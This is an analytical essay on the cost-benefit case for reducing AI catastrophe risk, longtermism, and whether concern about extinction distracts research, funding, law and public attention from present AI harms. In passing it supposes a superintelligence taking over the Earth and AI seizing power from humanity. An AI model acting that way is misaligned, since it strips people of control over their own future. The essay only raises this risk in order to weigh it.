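Public opinion on whether extinction is uniquely bad compared with near-extinction is easy to shift, so most people probably have no settled view. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite a survey in which 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

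Other critics appeal to special duties to the living, such as a parent's duties to their children or a company's duties to the people it has harmed. Longtermists can reply that such duties have limits, since a parent may not let a thousand strangers die to pay for a better school. But they need the stronger claim that strangers who may never exist can outweigh much of what we owe to people we know. The objection has little force against preventing a catastrophe in the next few decades, because such a catastrophe would also kill the parent's children.

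Another worry is that vast stakes could excuse present wrongs. Someone who believes that trillions of lives depend on the outcome might think this justifies lying to the public or bombing a rival country's data centre. Longtermists say that some moral prohibitions hold however much is at stake, but that is reassuring only if they keep to them under pressure. Shulman and Thornley think people have some reason to fear what longtermists would do with unaccountable power. They propose that longtermists commit to government policies that their fellow citizens would be willing to pay for. Giving up longtermism would not remove the temptation entirely, because governments have excused torture by pointing to threats to far fewer people than the 8 billion alive today.

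### If the danger never passes

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts the longtermists' moral premises for the sake of argument and challenges their arithmetic. Suppose that humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction in this century and in every later one, and that each century it survives is worth v. It has an 80% chance of surviving this century, a 64% chance of surviving the next one too, and so on. The expected value of the future is

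0.8v + 0.64v + 0.512v + … = 4v.

Now suppose that people halve this century's risk to 10% but cannot change the later risks. The sum becomes

0.9v + 0.72v + 0.576v + … = 4.5v.

That effort has added only 0.5v, the value of half a century. Removing this century's risk completely would still add only v, because humanity would face the same danger again next century.

High estimates of risk therefore do not strengthen the argument from the far future, and they can weaken it. If the risk were 2% in every century, halving it for this century would also add 0.5v. Removing one percentage point of this century's risk adds ten times as much value when the risk is 2% per century as when it is 20%.

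If each century contains 10 billion lives, 0.5v is 5 billion lives, which is still a great many. But on Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, the same cut in risk would save 10 trillion, or 2,000 times as many.

The best reply is Ord's, that the risk may fall sharply if humanity survives a dangerous period of a few centuries at most. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this period the "time of perils". With a 20% risk per century until the period ends, Thorstad's formula gives these values for halving this century's risk:

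| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8v | 1.8v | 0.6v | 0.5v |
| 0.1% | 80v | 14v | 1.9v | 0.5v |
| 0.01% | 800v | 135v | 15v | 0.5v |

The reply must assume both that the dangerous period will be short and that the risk afterwards will be very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first has a 64% chance of reaching Monday and should concentrate on surviving. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever happens today, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

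Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall. One is that humanity might become wiser, for instance by acting as one instead of as rival nations. But China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's population, so a world government would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either of them. That would not explain a 2,000-fold fall in risk, from 20% to 0.01%. Another reason is that people might settle other planets. This would protect them from asteroids, but asteroids are a very small part of the risk, and a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could probably reach Mars.

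The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the reply, but he objects that the main dangers come from new technology, not consumption. He adds that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that can push asteroids away from the Earth can also push them towards it.

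Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that matters most here, which is that AI itself could end the dangerous period. Building the first superintelligence may be a danger that humanity faces only once, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted could help them control other threats. If so, the risk might fall quickly. But then the far-future case for AI safety depends on AI being extraordinarily useful as well as dangerous, and on whoever controls it using it well for thousands of years.

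### The case for people alive today

None of this affects the simplest argument for preventing a catastrophe. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of extinction means

0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million expected deaths.

A 1% chance of killing all of the roughly 8 billion people alive amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than the roughly 62 million people who now die in a year from all causes. On a person-affecting view, every one of these deaths matters, and 1% is too large a probability to raise the problem of fanaticism. But the calculation assumes that people die. If AI took power from humanity without killing anyone, the loss would be much harder to measure.

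The figure of eighty million expected deaths measures the size of the problem but doesn't show how much good spending on it would do. Shulman and Thornley address this by applying the cost-benefit rules that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They calculate from Ord's estimates that Americans have on average about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, about ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

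Their argument has six steps:

1. A package of precautions would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes vaccine research, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research.
2. The package would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. A catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, so this would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
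4. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.
6. Around 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are alive today.

The package therefore passes the test even if future generations and foreigners are given no weight. If it reduces risk by 0.5 points, which is Shulman and Thornley's best guess, the benefits in step 5 would be more than five times the cost.

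The weakest part of the argument is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and saying that the package would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. Nobody can test this judgement. There is little room for error, because the benefit to Americans alive today would not cover the cost if the reduction were below about 0.08 points.

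The package is also mainly about pandemics. AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost, so the package could be worthwhile even if the AI part achieved nothing. But at the same value per life, the $10 billion would pay for itself even if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe by only about 0.002 percentage points, or 1 in 52,000.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers only the risk from AI. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's output per person. In Jones's main example, which gives no weight to future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing that risk every year for ten years.

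That is far too much by his own figures, because it would cost about $134,000 per person to reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a benefit worth only about $33,000. Jones's basic point still holds, because a cheaper programme could be worthwhile if the first few billion dollars reduced the risk much more than he assumes. In about a third of his simulations, the best policy is to spend nothing, mostly because the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it.

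A government's cost-benefit test is also much easier to pass than the comparison that effective altruists make between charities. If Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package prevents 0.1% of 5 billion deaths, it saves 5 million lives at $80,000 each. At their more optimistic 0.5%, each life costs $16,000. Bed nets save a life for about $5,500, so on either figure a donor who counts only people alive today should buy nets first. But everyone who needs a net would have one long before donors had spent $400 billion, and AI safety research may be more cost-effective than the package as a whole.

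### Choices that still need future people

Longtermism makes the most difference when the cost to the living is large and the reduction in risk is very small. Suppose a government could spend $1 trillion to remove a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. Among people alive today, this would save 8,000 lives in expectation, at $125 million each, which is more than ten times what the Department of Transportation would normally pay to save a life. If 10¹⁴ future lives count as well, the same money would save 100 million lives in expectation, at $10,000 each, which is far less than the Department would pay.

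Shulman and Thornley call this result "overshoot". A government that took it seriously might build underground colonies to restart civilisation, pay scientists to stay away from slightly risky research, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures. They argue that voters would reject such a policy and that longtermists should not ask governments for it.

The same problem arises in particle physics, where physicists have had to decide how sure they should be that a new collider will not destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that the acceptable risk depends on whether future lives count.

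Refuges are another example. A well-stocked bunker might let a few thousand people survive a catastrophe and rebuild, but it would do almost nothing for the other 8 billion. Only someone who cares about later generations has much reason to pay for it. Many living people do care, though, and Shulman and Thornley want governments to consider what citizens would pay for such things. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges without imposing longtermism on anybody.

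Longtermism can also change which catastrophe gets priority. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's prospects at 0.1%. For people alive today, nuclear war is therefore a much more serious threat than one would think from the second figure. A longtermist would move some of the money for preventing nuclear war to work on AI and engineered pandemics.

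The case for a long pause in AI development may depend most heavily on future people. Bostrom considers the interests of existing people only, and assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and disease. If people would live another 40 years on average without it and 1,400 years with it, building it immediately raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%:

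(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%.

This is Bostrom's simplest model, and he does not present it as a policy recommendation. It ignores, for example, that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. When he accounts for such caution, and for safety research that makes AI less dangerous over time, many of his scenarios favour a pause of a few months to a few years.

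A rough calculation shows why he rarely favours longer pauses. About 170,000 people die every day, or 620 million in ten years. If superintelligence would have saved them all, a ten-year pause would have to reduce the risk of extinction by nearly 8 percentage points to save as many living people as would die because of the delay. If extinction would also prevent 10¹⁴ future lives, a reduction of 0.001 percentage points would be enough.

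In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. Bostrom's result depends heavily on the promise of a cure for ageing, and it leaves out what many living people want for their grandchildren. Still, critics who reject longtermism on person-affecting grounds lose one argument for slowing AI down and may gain one for speeding it up.

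### How high the risk has to be

Refuting longtermism therefore defeats part of the case for AI safety. Without the appeal to future people, there is no good argument for making enormous sacrifices to reduce the risk by a tiny amount, or for putting AI ahead of malaria whatever the odds. But critics who want to dismiss AI safety altogether must also show that the risk is very low or that money cannot reduce it.

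The chance of extinction from AI at which safety work becomes worthwhile for people alive today depends on who is spending the money and how much of the risk the money removes. The table gives that chance for $1 billion of safety work. The government row uses Shulman and Thornley's value for living Americans, adjusted for a catastrophe that kills everyone.

| Decision | If $1 billion removes 1% of the risk | If $1 billion removes 0.01% of the risk |
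|---|---|---|
| The US government applies its usual cost-benefit test | About 1 in 9,000 | About 1 in 90 |
| A donor chooses between AI safety and bed nets | About 1 in 440 | About 1 in 4 |

If the risk is above the figure in the table, the money is worth spending with or without longtermism, though longtermism may affect how much more to spend. Below that figure, the decision depends on how much weight we give to future people.

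If the AI researchers' median of 5% is right and $1 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk, both the government and the donor should spend the money on reducing it, even without counting future people. If $1 billion would remove only a ten-thousandth of the risk, the government should still spend it, but the donor should buy bed nets unless future lives count.

Longtermism lowers these figures, but how far it lowers them depends on whether the danger passes. With 10¹⁴ future lives, the donor's 1 in 440 falls to about 1 in 5.5 million. If humanity instead faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, as in Thorstad's example, the donor's figure falls only to about 1 in 2,750.

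## Does work on catastrophe take research, money and law away from present harms?

The distraction argument is a causal claim, so testing it means asking what would have happened if people had worried less about catastrophe. Suppose grants for work on present harms rise from $50 million to $80 million while warnings of extinction spread. If the grants would otherwise have reached $100 million, the warnings cost this work $20 million. If they would have reached only $70 million, the warnings brought in an extra $10 million. A rise or fall in funding therefore can't show by itself whether the argument is right.

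### The argument in premises

Critics have mostly made the argument in newspapers and interviews, so Swoboda and colleagues restate it as a set of premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects on investment, executives, companies and politicians. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today. For each effect, they ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms.

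| Claimed effect | Verdict |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. More investment could also support work on present harms. |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | Executives are prominent because they already have power and money. Their lobbying could distract from present harms, but talk of existential risk does not cause it. |
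| Companies frame public debate around future risks | There is little evidence of this. If companies did it while playing down present harms, it could cause some distraction. |
| Political leaders focus their proposals on future AI | The evidence suggests otherwise, since politicians have passed laws on deepfakes and other present harms. |

They also reject the second premise, because attention to one danger of AI can increase attention to others. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. His affiliation is a reason to check their evidence carefully, but it doesn't justify dismissing it.

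Some of the evidence that work on catastrophe doesn't take resources from present harms is thin. To show that companies care about present harms, defenders of that work cite Google's decision to take Gemini's image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. But a company with an embarrassing product has to respond to complaints, whatever it would rather discuss. Defenders also cite the California governor's veto of a bill on catastrophic risk, but legislators had already spent months on the bill, and critics say such work takes time away from present harms.

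### A stronger version

The argument does not need claims about hype or the motives of executives. Roytburg and Miller describe a version in which talent, funding and attention are finite, and concern about existential risk diverts them from harms that fall mostly on marginalised people. Justice for these people then has to wait until somebody has dealt with the speculative risks. The reasoning can be set out in four steps:

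1. Some resources are fixed in the short run, such as a legislature's time or a regulator's expert staff.
2. Work on catastrophe uses some of these resources.
3. Some of what it uses would otherwise have gone to present harms.
4. So present harms receive less than they would have.

This could be true even if everyone who warns of catastrophe is sincere. The third step is the hardest to establish. Suppose a regulator has ten AI specialists working on fraud and discrimination, and the government tells it to watch for catastrophic risks too. If four specialists move to the new work and nobody replaces them, six remain on fraud and discrimination. If the government also funds six more specialists, four people can do the new work and twelve remain.

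A review of research on how people talk about AI, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), also distinguishes institutions from individuals. It cites a survey experiment in which reading about existential risk did not reduce people's concern about current harms, but notes that this result doesn't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Institutions have more trouble than individuals attending to both issues, since a committee can't debate two bills at the same time.

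### Grunewald's check in 2023

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a check that Grunewald published in 2023. Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and felt closer to the AI safety side, had noticed that people on both sides were asserting their views without looking at data. The check compared the periods before and after the warnings of that spring.

Google searches for AI ethics researchers and organisations mostly held steady or rose. Well-known critics gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation granted DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, $1.1 million over two years, up from $1 million over three years in 2021. President Biden's executive order on AI that autumn covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as the dangers of powerful models.

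Some evidence did suggest that concern about catastrophe crowds out attention to present harms. Searches about copyright seemed to fall when searches about existential risk rose, according to a simple statistical model that Grunewald admitted was inaccurate. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four round tables on risk were on subjects related to catastrophe. Grunewald considered this only weak evidence, because an international summit naturally concentrates on global dangers.

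Nobody seems to have updated the whole check since, though newer figures are available for research and money. The check is good evidence against a sudden collapse of interest in present harms in 2023. It provides little evidence about slower effects, because it covered less than a year and foundations can take longer than that to change their priorities.

### Research

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within either the safety or the ethics community, which is often taken as a sign of rivalry. They also found that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the two communities. Similarly, the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers.

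Roytburg and Miller also shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the same authors, and the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people hold most networks of co-authors together, so this result is very weak evidence about the divide between the two fields. In a more informative test, chains of at most five collaborations connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. The communities are farther apart than chance would explain, but the difference is moderate.

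Two fields can also be separate without one displacing the other. Dentists and cardiologists seldom write papers together, but that doesn't show that dentistry takes money from heart research. Colleagues who publish together may still compete for the same job. Looking for displacement requires tracking how much work each field produces over time.

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, a paper with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, provides yearly counts. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract:

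| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| AI safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| AI ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Everything else | 6,594 (94.9%) | 17,665 (87.6%) |

Safety research grew much faster than ethics research, but the number of ethics papers still nearly quadrupled, and their share of AI research rose slightly. Safety's gain in share therefore came from the rest of AI research. If safety had grown mainly by drawing researchers away from ethics, the share of ethics papers would probably have fallen.

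Ethics' share of papers did fall at the seven machine learning and language-processing conferences, where most technical work appears. It was down to 4.2% in 2025, while safety had reached 6.4%. This is the study's best evidence of displacement. But ethics researchers did not move to their own conferences, whose share of ethics papers fell from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25. The counts also don't show how many ethics papers there would have been if safety had stayed small.

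The size of the safety field depends on its definition. Roytburg and Miller count work on robustness and explainability as safety, while Silva and Oduro count only work on highly capable systems. Of the papers in both studies that Roytburg and Miller call safety, Silva and Oduro put only 27.3% in their own safety class. The two studies agree much more closely on which papers count as ethics.

Little of this safety research is directly about catastrophe. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) make up 72% of it. Control, deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk account for only 28 papers in six years, too few to have crowded out much other work. But worry about catastrophe has probably led many other researchers to study interpretability or alignment, so counting only these papers understates its influence.

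The answer also depends on what these researchers would otherwise be doing. MATS, one of the main training programmes in AI safety, began as a way to prepare software engineers for the field. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now takes several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. Without it, many of them would probably be writing ordinary software, not investigating biased welfare systems. An ethics laboratory has a stronger claim to have lost a researcher when one of its doctoral students leaves for a highly paid safety job.

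### Which harms count as safety

Silva and Oduro mainly object that the word "safety" leaves out harms such as racial discrimination. AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities in a model would require stronger safeguards. These concentrate on help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for racial discrimination, so they would require stronger safeguards for a model that could help someone make a nerve agent but not for one that consistently rated Black job applicants lower.

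Silva and Oduro call such harms "architecturally absent", meaning that the frameworks exclude them by design. They note two exceptions. The chipmaker NVIDIA includes "unlawful discrimination at scale" in its framework and sends such cases to an ethics committee, and the AI company Cohere covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. To explain why the frameworks generally omit these harms, they use the work of Sylvia Wynter, a theorist who argued that Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he were the whole of humanity. They also draw on Gebru and Torres's account of eugenics in the history of the AI safety movement.

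Of the 2,182 safety papers in the study, eight mention race and none names Black communities. This is partly because the study's rules classify most research on social bias as ethics. The researchers acknowledge this and add a test that depends less on those rules. Of all 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

A stronger example is research on safety measures that themselves do harm. Some researchers found that toxic-language filters or alignment training disadvantaged speakers of African American English. They presented this as an ethics problem, although a safeguard caused it, so an engineer who read only safety papers could easily miss it.

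These findings show that the two fields define safety in a way that excludes racial harm, but they don't show why. Companies may have written the frameworks for sudden and irreversible disasters and left discrimination to other policies and civil-rights law, which would be a simpler explanation than the influence of eugenics. The omission matters little if a company has a separate team that can stop a discriminatory product, but a great deal if the company can delay a release only under the framework.

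### Money

Thorstad writes that the singularity hypothesis helped shift giving from global health and development towards preventing existential catastrophe. He gives no funding figures, but Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funds both causes, so its accounts allow a partial test of his claim.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. In 2025 it also approved over $400 million to help people and farm animals, according to its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026). It then set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommended charities in 2026. GiveWell, which had not expected this support to continue beyond 2025, describes the amount as roughly in line with Coefficient Giving's past support.

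Coefficient Giving's total giving grew by more than 50% in 2025, to over $1 billion, an increase of at least $330 million. The extra $111 million for technical AI safety was at most a third of this, and the organisation did not have to cut other grants to pay for it. GiveWell expects its grants to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, up from $397 million in 2024. Global health may receive a smaller share of effective altruist giving than before, but the total it receives has not fallen.

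Thorstad is probably still right that AI has drawn money from global health, in the weaker sense that some of the money would otherwise have gone there. The letter acknowledges "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". If the $111 million increase in AI grants would otherwise have gone to bed nets, it would have saved about 20,000 people, at $5,500 per life. That is a loss whether or not the increase was worthwhile.

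The result is less helpful to critics who want more money for AI ethics. Donors in the effective altruism movement chose to fund AI safety over work on malaria, pandemics and farm animal welfare, and few of them had made algorithmic bias a priority. If they stopped worrying about AI catastrophe, most of the money would probably go back to those other causes, so their choice is more likely to hurt children at risk of malaria than victims of biased software.

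AI ethics mostly relies on other donors. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) announced that ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, would spend $500 million over five years to give people a stake in the future of AI. That averages $100 million a year, less than Coefficient Giving alone spent on technical AI safety in 2025, and some of it will go to the arts and education. The MacArthur Foundation reports that the first new grants came to $18 million, for purposes such as accountability, journalism and public education about AI.

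In November 2023 ten foundations had announced more than $200 million for similar work. Several of them took part in both pledges, so the two sums may overlap. Still, foundations are evidently continuing to fund work on present harms, and publicity about the dangers of AI may even have helped attract that money.

Some money from funders concerned with catastrophe also goes to work on more immediate issues. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient Giving programme worth $10 million to $30 million on how AI will affect health and well-being, particularly in poorer countries. It funds research and policy work on AI's risks and benefits, and excludes projects that only build new AI tools. The programme is small next to the safety grants, but it would probably not exist if Coefficient Giving had not become interested in powerful AI.

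### Law

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against disasters such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Swoboda and colleagues report that he said the bill might burden the state's AI companies, and that it concentrated on the largest models and overlooked smaller ones that could be just as disruptive. He also signed several bills on deepfakes that month.

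A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law. It requires developers of the most capable models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, and it bars them from punishing employees who warn about such risks. Within weeks he signed SB 243, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. But he vetoed SB 7, which would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers, because he thought its requirements were too broad.

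So California passed and rejected bills of both kinds. The vetoes of SB 1047 and SB 7 suggest that the burden on business mattered more than whether a harm was present or future. But SB 53 gives legal weight to the kind of framework that Silva and Oduro criticise, and a company can fully comply with SB 53 without testing for racial discrimination.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 addresses both catastrophic risks and present harms. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with weapons or loss of control. Organisations that supply or use "high-risk" systems, for instance in hiring, credit, welfare or policing, must keep records and provide human oversight, among other duties. These duties would apply to organisations supplying or using a model like the one in the Dutch benefits scandal.

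The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Those for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Rules about the most powerful models are now in force while much of the protection for job applicants and welfare claimants has to wait, as we would expect if the distraction argument were right.

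The European Commission, however, gave two reasons for the delay that have nothing to do with extinction. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and the Commission wanted to make compliance easier for business. The same amendment also banned AI apps that undress people in photographs, and the Act's earlier bans, on practices such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025.

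Concern about catastrophe could more plausibly affect such laws by giving politicians something easier to pass. A rule for a few large models meets less opposition than one for every hiring or welfare system, so a politician who wants to be seen to act on AI may pass the easier law and leave the harder one for later. The easier law would then have displaced the harder one, even if nobody intended it. But the harder law might have failed anyway, and the European and Californian cases do not show whether it would have.

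On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, including its provisions on bias and on testing powerful models. By May 2026 his administration was considering government evaluation of advanced models before release. Goldman (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model prompted this change. A government centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations.

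Goldman adds that officials justified the new plans mainly by national security, and much less by AI ethics or existential danger. The president who revoked the provisions on bias later called the danger of extinction a hoax, so his opposition to regulation explains their removal much better than fear of extinction does. The episode also shows that present harms can compete with each other, since cyberattacks are a current danger too.

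### Data that would settle the matter

The most useful data on research would track individual researchers. Roytburg and Miller's collection covers six years and 20,690 authors, so someone could count how many moved from ethics to safety, how many moved the other way, and how many came to safety from elsewhere in AI. If most newcomers to safety had previously published on ethics, and nobody replaced them there, the argument that safety takes research away from present harms would be much stronger. Applications to doctoral programmes would also help, because they show what students wanted to study before a safety laboratory offered them a place or a grant.

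To tell whether work on catastrophe takes money from present harms, one would need to know what each donor would otherwise have funded. Coefficient Giving says it tries to spend so that an extra dollar does about the same good in each of its funds, which requires it to compare grants across causes. It could publish the best proposals it turned down and say what it would have funded if its AI budget had been smaller. Foundations that support AI ethics could report whether any donor had left them to fund work on catastrophe, or had first become interested in AI because of that work.

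Researchers could study the effect on law by comparing legislatures that took up a bill on catastrophic risk with similar ones that did not. Suppose each group used to pass four laws a year on present harms from AI. If the first group then passes six and the second passes eight, the catastrophe bills may have displaced two laws a year, even though both groups passed more than before. The comparison would be misleading if the first group also had more technology lobbyists, so researchers would need to allow for that. Records of committee hours and staff assignments would show whether the same people had to put one bill aside to work on the other.

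## Does talk of catastrophe make the public care less about present harms?

Newspaper readers don't have to divide a budget or committee time between risks, so worrying about one danger need not make them worry less about another. But a story about human extinction could make a biased hiring tool seem trivial. One effect that Swoboda and colleagues identify in the distraction argument is that companies steer public debate towards future risks. This would do much more damage if readers then cared less about present ones.

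Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested on 10,800 people whether talk of catastrophe makes the public care less about present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), is still the most direct evidence on the question.

### Three experiments

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024: one with 3,000 Americans in February, one with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and one with 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

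One group read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

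Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated AI's capability by answering how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this wording might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about the likelihood of each outcome within ten years and its impact if it happened. In Study 3 they asked for ratings of capability, likelihood and impact.

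These are the main effects of reading the existential headlines:

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
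| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and 0.00 means less than 0.005. Researchers usually take a result seriously if P is below 0.05. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and about three of those tests would fall below 0.05 by luck even if no headline affected anyone. The adjusted P values are higher to allow for this.

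As expected, the headlines increased fears of catastrophe, raising the perceived capability of AI to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, the changes in the other seven rows should be negative, but six of the seven are positive. Most of those six could easily be chance. Only the 0.18 rise in Study 1 remains statistically significant after the adjustment.

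The exception is in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened (a fall of 0.42). This is what the critics predict. The adjusted P of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but that is a poor reason to ignore the result, since a P of 0.049 would be almost equally strong evidence.

A better reason for doubt is that Study 3, which had more participants, found a small rise instead. The two results average to a fall of about 0.15 points, too small to distinguish from zero in samples of this size. However, half the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were, so the headlines may have affected British readers differently. Participants in Study 2 also rated only one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, while those in Study 3 rated all of them.

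Failing to find an effect is informative only if the study was large enough to detect one. The P values in Study 3 imply that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the three ten-point scales is unlikely, but a smaller fall is still possible. Hoes and Gilardi's title therefore claims more than their results show. In the text, they more carefully describe the results as a lack of consistent evidence for distraction.

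They also conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Participants rated immediate harms higher on capability and likelihood, but about the same as existential harms on impact. Deepfakes already exist, so anyone should rate them as more likely than extinction within ten years. That doesn't show greater concern, since a person can worry more about an unlikely house fire than a likely parking fine.

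### The limits of five headlines

Participants read the headlines once and answered in the same survey, so the experiments cannot show the effect of reading such stories every week. By February 2024 everyone in the study, including the control group, had also lived through almost a year of prominent warnings about extinction. If those warnings had already reduced concern about present harms, they would have done so in every group, and five more headlines might have made little difference.

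The questionnaire could also miss one kind of distraction. When newspapers give their space to extinction, a reader may never hear about a wrongful arrest or a family falsely accused of fraud. Hoes and Gilardi named the harms they asked people to rate, so they could find out whether a reader dismisses a present harm, but not whether the reader would have thought of it unprompted.

Rating each harm on a separate scale also doesn't require people to choose between them. Someone can rate both biased software and extinction nine out of ten, and then donate only to prevent extinction.

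The experiments did not test editors, donors and legislators, who do have to choose which risks to prioritise. A small change in what editors commission could affect millions of readers, even if no single reader reacts to a headline as the critics fear. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

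### Which warnings move people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about AI harms on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk.

Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages, and the person chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. People therefore had to choose between messages, which they would not have to do if they rated each one separately. Each person saw each message about three times on average, alongside different messages, so the researchers could place all 18 on one scale.

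Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk came last. *From catastrophic to concrete*, the Centre for Future Generations' summary of the study, calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics". That is a slight exaggeration, since existential risk came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

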